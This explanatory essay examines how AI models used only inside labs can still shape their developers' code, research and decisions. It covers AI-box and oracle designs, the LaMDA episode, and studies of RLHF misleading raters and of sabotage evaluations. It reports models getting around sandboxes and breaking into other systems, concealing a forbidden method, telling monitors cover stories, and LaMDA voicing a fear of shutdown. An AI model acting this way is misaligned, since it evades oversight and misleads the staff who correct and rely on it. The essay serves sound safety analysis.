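# How an AI model kept inside the lab can still influence its developers' decisions

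## Models that stay inside the lab and the people who use them

After an AI company finishes training a model, its own staff are nearly the only users for weeks or months before the public gets access. They test it and use it to write software, generate training data and work on research problems. Some models are never released, because the developer judges them too dangerous to sell or prefers to keep them for speeding up its own research. Staff act on a model's answers, so those answers can affect the code the company runs, the findings it believes and the models it trains later.

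An undeployed model is one that nobody outside its developer, apart from invited testers, can use. Internal deployment means making a model available for work only inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, uses nearly the same definition, though statutes define it differently. An undeployed model can be in internal deployment, because "undeployed" refers only to outside access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life cycle into three stages: research in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), internal deployment and external deployment. An undeployed model is in one of the first two.

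Confinement means keeping a model's weights, network access and users within the lab. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. An escape is a failure of confinement in which a model acts outside the systems it was meant to stay in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one that happened during the company's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. A model can also influence developers without escaping, entirely through outputs that somebody asked for, on a system that works as designed.

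### What staff do with an unreleased model

Evaluators usually test the model first, looking for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and advise on how the company may use it. Engineers then have the model work on the company's software and merge some of the code it writes into the shared code that the company runs. Researchers have it plan and run experiments. The model may also write training material. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained one of its 2026 models partly on synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models.

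Stix and colleagues identify two ways in which in-house use differs from a customer's use. Privileged access means that particular people inside the company, and sometimes other AI systems there, can use a model that outsiders cannot. Privileged application means that the company uses the model for its most valuable work, above all its own AI research. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and private code. Staff can also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public version's safeguards.

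Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, shows how quickly access to a model can expand from a few testers to staff across a lab. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an initial 24-hour window in which only a small testing group could use the first deployable version. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic employees. (Alignment concerns whether a model behaves as its developers intend; interpretability is the study of what goes on inside it.) The teams compiled a single recommendation, research leaders reviewed it, and on February 24 the company opened the model to widespread internal use, including in coding tools that act on Anthropic's own systems.

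Six weeks then passed before the announcement, which Delaney and colleagues treat as a minimum. Even in April, Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. The model was then, strictly speaking, deployed, though almost nobody could use it.

By then Mythos Preview's outputs had reached people with very different jobs. Engineers and researchers across the company worked with it daily, and research leaders had read a summary of its test results. The official responsible for Anthropic's safety policy had to judge whether the model could substitute for the company's researchers, and did so by talking to employees and watching how research was going. A model's output can therefore affect a decision through colleagues' impressions, even if the decision-maker never reads it. An automated system also screened records of the model's sessions, and Anthropic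 used Claude to find and summarise examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes, which people then checked.

How long models stay internal varies a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could confirm only that outside testers had three weeks with it before launch, and they note that testing inside the company may have lasted longer. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the most powerful systems are normally kept internal for months. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of systems to be used only inside the company for as long as they are in service, and Anthropic already has one internal-only model, "Model 2". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, found people at Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.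 An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### The model stays and the mathematics leaves

What a model writes can reach the public even if the model is kept inside the lab. The clearest evidence is a body of publicly available mathematics produced by models that almost nobody can use.

In early October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by a model it had not released (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT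 Pro. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion." Other people still have to read the papers, place them in context and build on them, all of which they can do without using the model.

In the second case, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on Anthropic's staff, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mills reports that Alpöge worked with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The announcement was four pages long and the work behind it more than 250,000, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, adds that Alpöge shared millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check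 a proof step by step. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he had presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

In both cases, people released the results because they were good, and no model escaped. OpenAI chose to publish, and Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive about announcing the proof before announcing it. Number theory has changed, regardless of what happens to that version of Claude.

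### From an output to a lasting change

A channel is a route by which a model's output changes what developers believe, decide or build. Each one runs through the same four steps:

1. The model produces an output, such as an answer, a piece of code, a test result or a set of training examples.
2. A person or an automated system takes it up, by believing it, merging it or passing it on.
3. A decision or an artefact changes: the company approves a model for wider use, drops a line of research, or runs different code.
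4. The change outlasts the session in which the model produced the output.

The fourth step separates consequential influence from ordinary conversation. If a developer notices that an answer is wrong and closes the window, nothing at the lab changes, but a wrong answer that goes into shared code or a training set stays there even after the model is switched off.

A small episode from 2026 involves all four. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff also tried the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model devised an effective new schedule, known as PowerCool, for shrinking the adjustments made during training.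 It had been told to report its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which asked for a public submission, and got around its sandbox to make one.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One of those entries came from another company's test of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which found the submission, built on its method and credited it. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to its model, then restored limited access once it had added safeguards. The pause ended the model's sessions, but people could still use the training method. The method could have influenced OpenAI even if the model had not escaped by posting publicly. If the model had posted only on Slack, its developers would still have read the idea, and they were better placed than anyone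 to use it on a larger model.

Checking can stop a mistaken belief about a model from influencing its developers' decisions. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each one and found the contribution real but smaller, or of a different kind, than staff had first thought. In some apparent discoveries, the model had competently carried out a human's plan. The follow-up corrected staff's overestimates before they could settle the company's judgement of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic concedes that it followed up only the positive claims, so nobody knows how many contributions staff underrated.

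### Help, error and steering

This influence can come from three sources, the most common being help that somebody asked for. Anthropic surveyed technical staff about how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with working without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about four times. Self-reports are weak evidence, and Anthropic estimates that the gain translates into less than a doubling of overall research progress, partly because testing promising ideas still takes computing power. Even a much smaller productivity gain would indicate that the model contributes to a great deal of the company's daily work.

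The second source is honest error or bias, where the output misleads without the model aiming to mislead. In one session, Mythos Preview wrote a long technical tutorial for an Anthropic employee, who caught four factual errors in it and kept finding mistakes after asking twice for a fact-check. In the same session, the model mistook a training run's target for its progress and reported that the run had finished, with 100% of the target reached. The employee rightly doubted the claim, but a busier reader might have gone on to evaluate a half-trained model. Delaney and colleagues call failures of this kind important but leave them out of their guide to risk reporting because it deals with intentional or goal-directed harm. A study of influence has to include them, because a mistaken line of code that gets merged runs just as a malicious one would.

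The third is deliberate steering, in which the model selects its output to give the reader a false picture, or to move a decision in a direction the reader has not asked for and would reject on seeing how it was done. "Deliberate" describes how the output came about and does not imply that the model has experiences. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists possible forms in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*: a model in internal use might sabotage further AI research, or gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion.

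The evidence from real use is more limited. An earlier version of Mythos Preview came upon the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions prohibited. It then worked the problem another way and reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate, which would have hidden what had happened. Anthropic puts apparent concealment at under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, and found no clear cases in the final version. It concluded that the model was trying to finish the task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. This is good evidence that a model can conceal things from the staff who rely on it, but much weaker evidence that one has tried to steer its developer towards a goal.

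Outside observers can't always tell error from steering. When asked to make a program faster, Mythos Preview at one point ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded an unusually quick run as a new best. All the numbers were real, but in its own notes the model called the result a "lucky measurement." Anthropic presents the episode as a shortcoming in research skill, which may well be right, but someone who saw only the headline figure would have formed the same false belief in either case. The difference matters most for the remedy, because careful checking catches honest mistakes at some steady rate, while a model that steers may learn what the checks miss.

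Influence is not a fault in itself. A company builds a model to change what its people can do, and an evaluator needs to learn something from the model's answers. Warranted influence works by giving developers accurate information or sound reasons. Another of Anthropic's examples shows the difference within a single conversation. An employee asked Mythos Preview whether a piece of padding in some code was necessary, which depended on whether Anthropic's own interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model first answered that it does, and explained the padding with a theory it soon withdrew. It then answered, just as confidently, that the interface rejects them. It tested this only after the employee asked, by sending two messages in a row, and the interface accepted them. The first answer was correct but the reason given for it was poor, so an employee who believed it would have had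 little basis for doubting the second. The test result gave the employee a sound reason to accept the first answer.

If the proof checker Lean verified a 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would have good reason to trust the result long before anyone had understood the whole proof. Many of a lab's decisions can't be checked this way. To decide whether a research result matters, or whether a model is ready for wider use within the company, staff must weigh the reasons in front of them, and the model may have written some of those reasons.

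## The argument that a confined model can do little harm

If nobody outside a lab can use a model, it seems to follow that the model can do little harm outside the lab. Much of AI safety policy rests on that thought. Written out in full, it needs three premises:

1. A model can do harm only by having effects on the world.
2. A confined model affects only the lab, meaning its developer's staff and systems.
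3. The lab's staff and systems do not pass harmful effects on to anybody else.
4. Therefore a confined model can do little harm.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second, a claim about security, is true as long as confinement works. Confinement failed several times in 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other companies' systems (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Even perfect security would not establish the third premise. A lab could prevent every escape and still sell a product containing faulty code that a confined model wrote, or publish a false result because its researchers believed the model's analysis.

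### The premise that usually goes unstated

People who rely on the argument rarely mention the third premise. METR observed in January 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers concentrated on tests before public release, which amounts to "treating undeployed AI systems as completely safe." METR links this focus to an analogy with consumer products. Carmakers crash-test their cars, and toymakers check for choking hazards, because the main danger is to customers, who aren't exposed until the product is sold. But unlike a car or a toy, an AI model can advise its developers and help design later models before it is released. METR prefers a comparison with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong precautions long before deployment.

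Meta's 2025 safety framework relied, at one of its risk levels, on the unstated premise that a confined model can do little harm. According to Techzine, when Meta judged a model to be high-risk, it would limit access inside the company and withhold the model from the public until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Limiting access reduces the number of people who might misuse or leak the model, but it doesn't help the remaining users spot a bad answer. For models at the top level, "critical", Meta promised to halt the research as well. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* now lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks it covers and ties both developing and deploying a dangerous model to safeguards.

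The argument works for some harms even without the third premise. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent outsiders from using a model to commit cybercrime or learn how to build weapons of mass destruction. Those harms require an outside user, and a confined model has none. The argument is much weaker for harms that require only an employee who trusts the model.

### What the literature on confinement assumes about the reader

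The term "confined" comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, as a firm might run a purchased payroll program on its salary records. The program could leak the data to its owner by writing it to a file that the owner collects later, hiding a few bits in the invoice, or varying how heavily it loads the machine so that another program can read the pattern. Lampson called a program confined if it could not transmit information to any other program "except its caller."

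That exception is a problem for an AI lab, because running the program is pointless unless the caller receives the output. Lampson knew that a program could also injure its customer by failing to do what its seller promised. He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and he set the problem aside. He took some comfort that a customer who gets bad results at least has them as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves none. That evidence helps with payroll, where underpaid staff soon complain, but it helps less when a researcher gets a plausible analysis and never discovers the mistake in it.

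One of Lampson's rules comes close to the third premise. If a confined program calls a second program, the second must be either trusted or confined too, because otherwise the data will leak through it. An engineer who reads a model's output is in the position of that second program. Labs can't confine their engineers, so they have to trust them. Lampson's trusted program only had to keep data private and not help others leak it, but an engineer must also judge whether the model's output is correct and safe to use.

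By 2002 the worry had shifted from programs leaking information to machines persuading people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought that an AI smarter than any human would be safe in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. He answered, "Humans are not secure," and proposed a game to demonstrate it. One player plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They type to each other for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper can always refuse. Yudkowsky played the AI twice that year, agreeing to pay $10 if he failed the first time and $20 the second. The gatekeeper released him in both games, and he declines to say how he did it.

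Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence," and the rules he wrote afterwards limit what they can show about a lab. Some rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper plays alone and may not talk to friends, and the AI player dictates the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the AI player announces a cure for cancer, the cure works, whereas a real lab could have a second team test it. Another rule makes the game harder for the AI than real life would be, because only a voluntary release counts as a win. A gatekeeper can accept the blueprint for a dangerous device without losing, so a model that got an engineer to merge harmful code would still lose the game. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI can also win by passing off a "Trojan Horse gift", with a third person as judge, which would be much closer to the situation inside a lab.

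The philosopher David Chalmers considered building AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, so that people could study it before deciding whether to let it act in the real world. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is useful only if it has some effect on people, and merely watching the simulation lets information out. He also thought that a system far more intelligent than people, if it knew enough about human psychology, could work out what would make its observers release it. He therefore proposed keeping information from leaking in as well, by not talking to the system or giving it human texts. Today's language models don't meet that condition, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing and then talk to them. Chalmers still thought simulated worlds were worth using for early systems,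 which people might watch for a while without giving them any control.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied oracles, AIs that do nothing in the world except answer questions, and found that even such narrow systems are hard to control. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the box works perfectly and point out that the AI can still affect the world through its answers. It might feign benevolence, or bribe or blackmail the people who question it. It might also give answers whose consequences eventually lead to its release.

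For Yudkowsky, Chalmers and the oracle theorists, the person reading a model's output matters mainly because that person can release the model. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's setup, the oracle chooses one output from a set, at least one output leads to its escape, and escaping earns the highest possible reward, so any competent oracle chooses an output that lets it escape. But staff at an AI company can do many things with a model's output besides releasing the model. Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs are still useful here because they limit or redirect the oracle's influence on its readers, whatever those readers might do as a result.

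### An oracle that can only choose from a list

The first design is a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a fixed list that people have checked in advance. With n answers on the list, one choice conveys at most log₂(n) bits, where a bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. Ten answers give about 3.3 bits, and 1,024 give 10. The oracle can't include an argument, a threat or working code in its reply, because none of these is on the list.

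The limit applies to each answer, so the total information the oracle can send grows with the number of answers. A thousand choices from a list of ten carry about 3,300 bits, enough for roughly 400 characters of plain text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each episode to end with its own reward, so that the oracle gains nothing from spreading a message over many questions.

They also warn against splitting a question between two oracles. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit reply. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is sound if they can check the first half before running the second oracle. If they can only check the halves together, the two oracles could each supply part of a dangerous ten-bit message, even if each half would be safe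 on its own.

A small answer can also have large consequences. "Yes" is one bit even when the question is whether to give a new model to the whole company. The design restricts what an oracle can tell its reader, but the reader chooses how important a decision to base on the answer.

Some answers come true because the oracle gave them. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push up the price. A lab that asks which research project will succeed has the same problem, since it will presumably fund the project the oracle names and never learn how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a random project from the list and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. This is a sensible test, though the lab has to fund a second project each time it asks.

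### An oracle that earns nothing when people read it

The second design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the gain from self-fulfilling answers. An experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke with 26 fictional companies shows where that gain comes from. Investors and customers react to published forecasts. If a company would make a profit of 6 without a published forecast, publishing one changes the profit to 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 produces a profit of 7.8 and is therefore wrong.

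An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy can do better by forecasting 10.5. The profit is then 4.2 plus 6.3, which is exactly 10.5, so the forecast gets a perfect score. It has also raised the company's profit by 75%. This can happen without any intent to harm, because readers react to the forecast and the scoring favours whichever forecast their reaction will make true.

A counterfactual oracle works as follows:

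1. People ask about something that a computer can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer before anybody knows whether people will see it.
3. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, with a small probability p, the system erases the answer instead. Nobody ever reads it. An automatic scorer keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle according to how close it came.

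In a formula, where 1[erased] equals 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 if it did not:

reward = 1[erased] × score(answer, outcome)

The average reward for any given answer is then

p × (average score when nobody reads it) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term covers every case in which the answer could influence someone, and it is zero whatever the readers do, even if the answer persuades them to hand over the company. In the first term nobody saw the answer, so it can't change the outcome, and the profit is 6 whether the oracle wrote 6 or 10.5. If the score is minus the squared error, an answer of 6 scores 0 and an answer of 10.5 scores −20.25, so the oracle does best by writing 6. Where the outcome is uncertain, the same score is highest on average when the answer equals the outcome's expected value. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks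 with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a diagram of causes, in which the actual world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way. Its error fell to zero in the episodes where nobody read the forecast and stayed above zero in the episodes where people did. The drawback of the design is that it predicts what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The forecast of 6 is correct in that case, but when someone does read it, the profit is 7.8.

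A counterfactual oracle has an advantage in giving warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions they can prove false. If an ordinary oracle forecasts an accident and the staff prevent it, the forecast was wrong and the oracle loses its reward. A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody heard the warning, which is what the staff need to know. The paper also describes a version in which the erasure happens only in the system's planning, where the system computes the best answer for an imagined world in which nobody reads it.

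The proof holds only if the oracle is off before anybody reads the answer and has no way of manipulating the automatic scorer. It also requires that people not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle's best answer would then have to account for the effect of people reading the second oracle's answer. Even if these conditions hold, the design removes a reward for influencing people but not the influence itself, so investors still react to the forecast of 6. It also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion, raises further doubts about whether the design rules out all manipulative behaviour and whether the idea is useful beyond confined question-answering systems.

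### Why a lab can't run its research this way

The second doubt is the serious one for an AI company, whose models do far more than answer questions. The programs they write are too long and varied for anyone to list and approve beforehand. Parekh (2026), in the investor's newsletter *AI*, reports a research run at Anthropic of 31 million tokens (words or parts of words) in about 36 hours. Even at one bit per token, that is over nine million times as much information as one choice from ten options. Nobody had approved it in advance, though presumably nobody read all of it.

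The counterfactual design has no such limit on length, but its answers are hard to score. A computer can grade some code that no person will ever read by running tests on it or timing it. But an engineer also needs to know whether the code will cause trouble after six months in the company's systems, which can be observed only if somebody merges it. Research proposals are even harder to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work gives useful answers only if somebody actually tests the treatment after an erasure. A lab would likewise have to run a share of its experiments without any researcher having read the model's prediction, solely so that the model's reward depends on results its predictions could not have influenced.

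Both designs also depend on short, separate episodes. *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, concedes that this safety rules out long discussions to clarify terms. Work inside a lab consists largely of such discussions. The employee who asked Mythos Preview about padding in some code got a reliable answer only by going back to it several times. Each follow-up was a reaction to the previous answer, so a reward for the whole session would depend partly on how the model's earlier answers had affected the employee, which is what both designs are meant to prevent.

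A lab could still use an oracle for an occasional well-defined decision, such as which of ten planned training runs to start first. For most other work, the lab wants the model's influence, because it wants the model's code in its systems and the model's ideas in its experiments. The lab therefore has to give up the guarantees and rely on its staff to catch what is harmful, as the third premise assumes they will.

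### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026 the argument became a practical question for Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates within the companies, where many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some propose keeping frontier models for internal use only. Others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

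The case for the first proposal is reasonable. A model with no outside users can't help a stranger break into a hospital's computers, and a company can stop using a model internally faster than it can withdraw a service that thousands of customers depend on. METR, which is critical of secret development, grants that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection. Mills describes a version in which the top companies keep the strongest models to themselves, but the public could still get some of the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics.

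That version depends heavily on the third premise, because the lab would be deliberately passing on the model's effects as a business and counting on its staff to hold back the harmful ones. Evidence from the debate itself makes it doubtful that they could. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning, or supplied a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. But if their account is right, it is as much a reason to worry about using the models inside the company as about selling them, because employees would be reading the cover stories.

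Anthropic's spokesperson similarly denied that keeping a model internal makes it safe, saying that the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves." The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its model releases. A slower release protects the public from whatever a model would do when customers use it, but it also means that staff work with the model for longer before anyone outside can examine it.

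People who use a model inside the lab may also have fewer safeguards. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs often haven't been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Chan was talking mainly about security, and the missing safeguards include the monitoring that companies apply to their public models. If this is common practice, keeping a model internal could mean that its output goes through fewer checks before people act on it.

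METR also objects that employees might misuse a powerful model themselves, for ideological or practical reasons, and that most people would not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use it. It adds that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but someone could still steal the trained weights. METR therefore wants labs to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to disclose how they manage the risks of unreleased models.

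One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully." Such a model would first have to trick the staff who use it every day. Unlike the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's two games, they can consult colleagues and run their own tests. The games are therefore a poor guide to how staff would fare, and experiments on persuasion are a better one.

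## How a model can persuade the people who judge it

By the time staff first use a new language model, training has rewarded it for giving answers that people like. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the original model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls positive human feedback "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour", because raters make mistakes and have biases.

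Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and raters approve every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 70%. Training can raise that rate to 80% by teaching the model to answer two-thirds of the questions correctly. Training can also reach 80% with no gain in accuracy, and without the model aiming to deceive anyone, if the wrong answers become plausible enough that raters approve 60% of them. The reward is the same either way, and the second route may be easier on hard questions.

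### Argument, flattery, tone and sympathy

The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separates rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's ability to reason. Influence through a sound argument is therefore warranted. But a bad argument can look much like a sound one, and a reader needs time to tell them apart.

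Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means telling people what they want to hear, such as that their experiment worked. A confident tone can make a reader check less, though Mythos Preview gave two contradictory answers about Anthropic's interface in an equally confident tone.

A model can appeal to sympathy by describing a fear or a wish of its own, and the listener starts to feel an obligation towards it. An engineer can test a claim about code by running the code, but nobody has a comparable test for a claim about fear. The best-known case of an unreleased model winning over one of its testers involved a claim about fear.

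### The engineer who believed LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA, the company's unreleased system for building chatbots. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that he had signed up to test whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. He asked it about religion to look for bias, then continued out of personal interest, according to Michigan Public (2022). "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said.

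Lemoine was persuaded partly by LaMDA's arguments. Isaac Asimov's fictional third law of robotics requires robots to protect themselves unless a human orders otherwise or would come to harm. Lemoine thought this amounted to building slaves. LaMDA asked him whether a butler is a slave. He answered that a butler gets paid, and LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. Lemoine changed his mind about the law, and took the reply as a sign that LaMDA was aware of its own needs. Other answers appealed to his sympathy. LaMDA said it had "a very deep fear of being turned off", which would be "exactly like death".

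In April 2022 he sent top executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" containing some of these exchanges. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into his claims and dismissed them.

Lemoine continued to speak for the model. *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* (Story, 2022) records his claim that LaMDA wanted researchers to seek its consent. *I'm not a robot* (InDaily Queensland, 2022) adds that, by his account, it asked Google to treat it as an employee rather than as property. He invited a lawyer to represent it. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that he later said LaMDA had asked him to find a lawyer and he had only made the introduction. He also spoke to a representative of the US House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical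 activities.

Google put Lemoine on paid leave on June 6 for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he emailed a 200-person mailing list, saying that LaMDA was sentient and asking colleagues to take care of it. Nobody replied. He then went public, and in July Google fired him for violating its employment and data security policies. According to CNN (2022), the company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said it had reviewed them extensively. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quotes Google as saying that LaMDA had been through 11 separate reviews. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim*, reports that almost all outside experts thought Lemoine was wrong.

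Lemoine himself gave one of the best reasons to doubt his reading. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like one, "So it thought you wanted it to be a robot." But if LaMDA gave Tiku the answer her questions seemed to invite, it may have done the same for him. The transcript he published is also weakened by editing. Lemoine (2022) explains in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a collaborator joined several sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts, though never LaMDA's answers. He also told Tiku that he had concluded, as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment.

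LaMDA's influence got through two of the four steps from an output to a lasting change. It changed what a tester believed, and he acted on that belief and lost his job for it, but Google did not accept his view of the model. The people who reviewed his claim had not taken part in his conversations, which was a useful safeguard, though they could be swayed by the model too. Days before the story broke, Agüera y Arcas wrote of his own sessions with LaMDA that he "increasingly felt like I was talking to something intelligent."

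One case can't show how common this is. Lemoine, an ordained mystic priest, was unusual at Google, although the former co-lead of its Ethical AI team used to introduce him to newcomers as the company's conscience. His case is known because he told the press, but a tester whom a model persuaded to overlook a minor fault would have nothing to report.

### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the programming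 task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. It did change the raters' verdicts:

| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
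| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since raters on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so raters fell back on running a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, yet its mistake was much easier to spot. The training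 reward helps explain this, because the model earned it by passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the study's code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR Blogposts, reports that the code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of examples. The reward model was not given the passage. Under these conditions, the model could only learn to sound right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave both models the full text and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading pattern disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human raters.

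The raters did accept more wrong answers, but it is doubtful that ordinary RLHF was the cause. Chandna and colleagues still think that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. Their repair also suggests that misleading answers are more of a concern when the model can't find the right answer and the person grading it can't recognise one. The bugs accidentally created roughly this situation, which a developer can fix by restoring the missing text to the reading test. The same situation may arise on an open research problem, where no such fix is available.

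### Telling a model to mislead

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes four tests of whether a model could succeed at sabotage, which means deliberately damaging work or decisions while appearing to help. Researchers asked for the sabotage or trained a model to do it, whereas Wen's models had no instruction to deceive anyone.

In the test closest to persuasion, "human decision sabotage", participants made fictional business decisions using more documents than they could read without a model's help. Some worked with a model that had secret instructions to steer them to the wrong decision, either subtly or aggressively, and others with a model that had no such instructions. Participants with the most aggressive model chose correctly less often, but they also became more suspicious of it. The subtler models had no statistically significant effect. Many participants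 noticed the attempt or discovered it when they checked the model's work, while others accepted its advice without question. Anthropic therefore warned that apathy or excessive trust, more than the model's skill, might explain the bad decisions. Busy lab staff might also accept a model's advice without checking it.

In the other three tests, models took over most of the checking:

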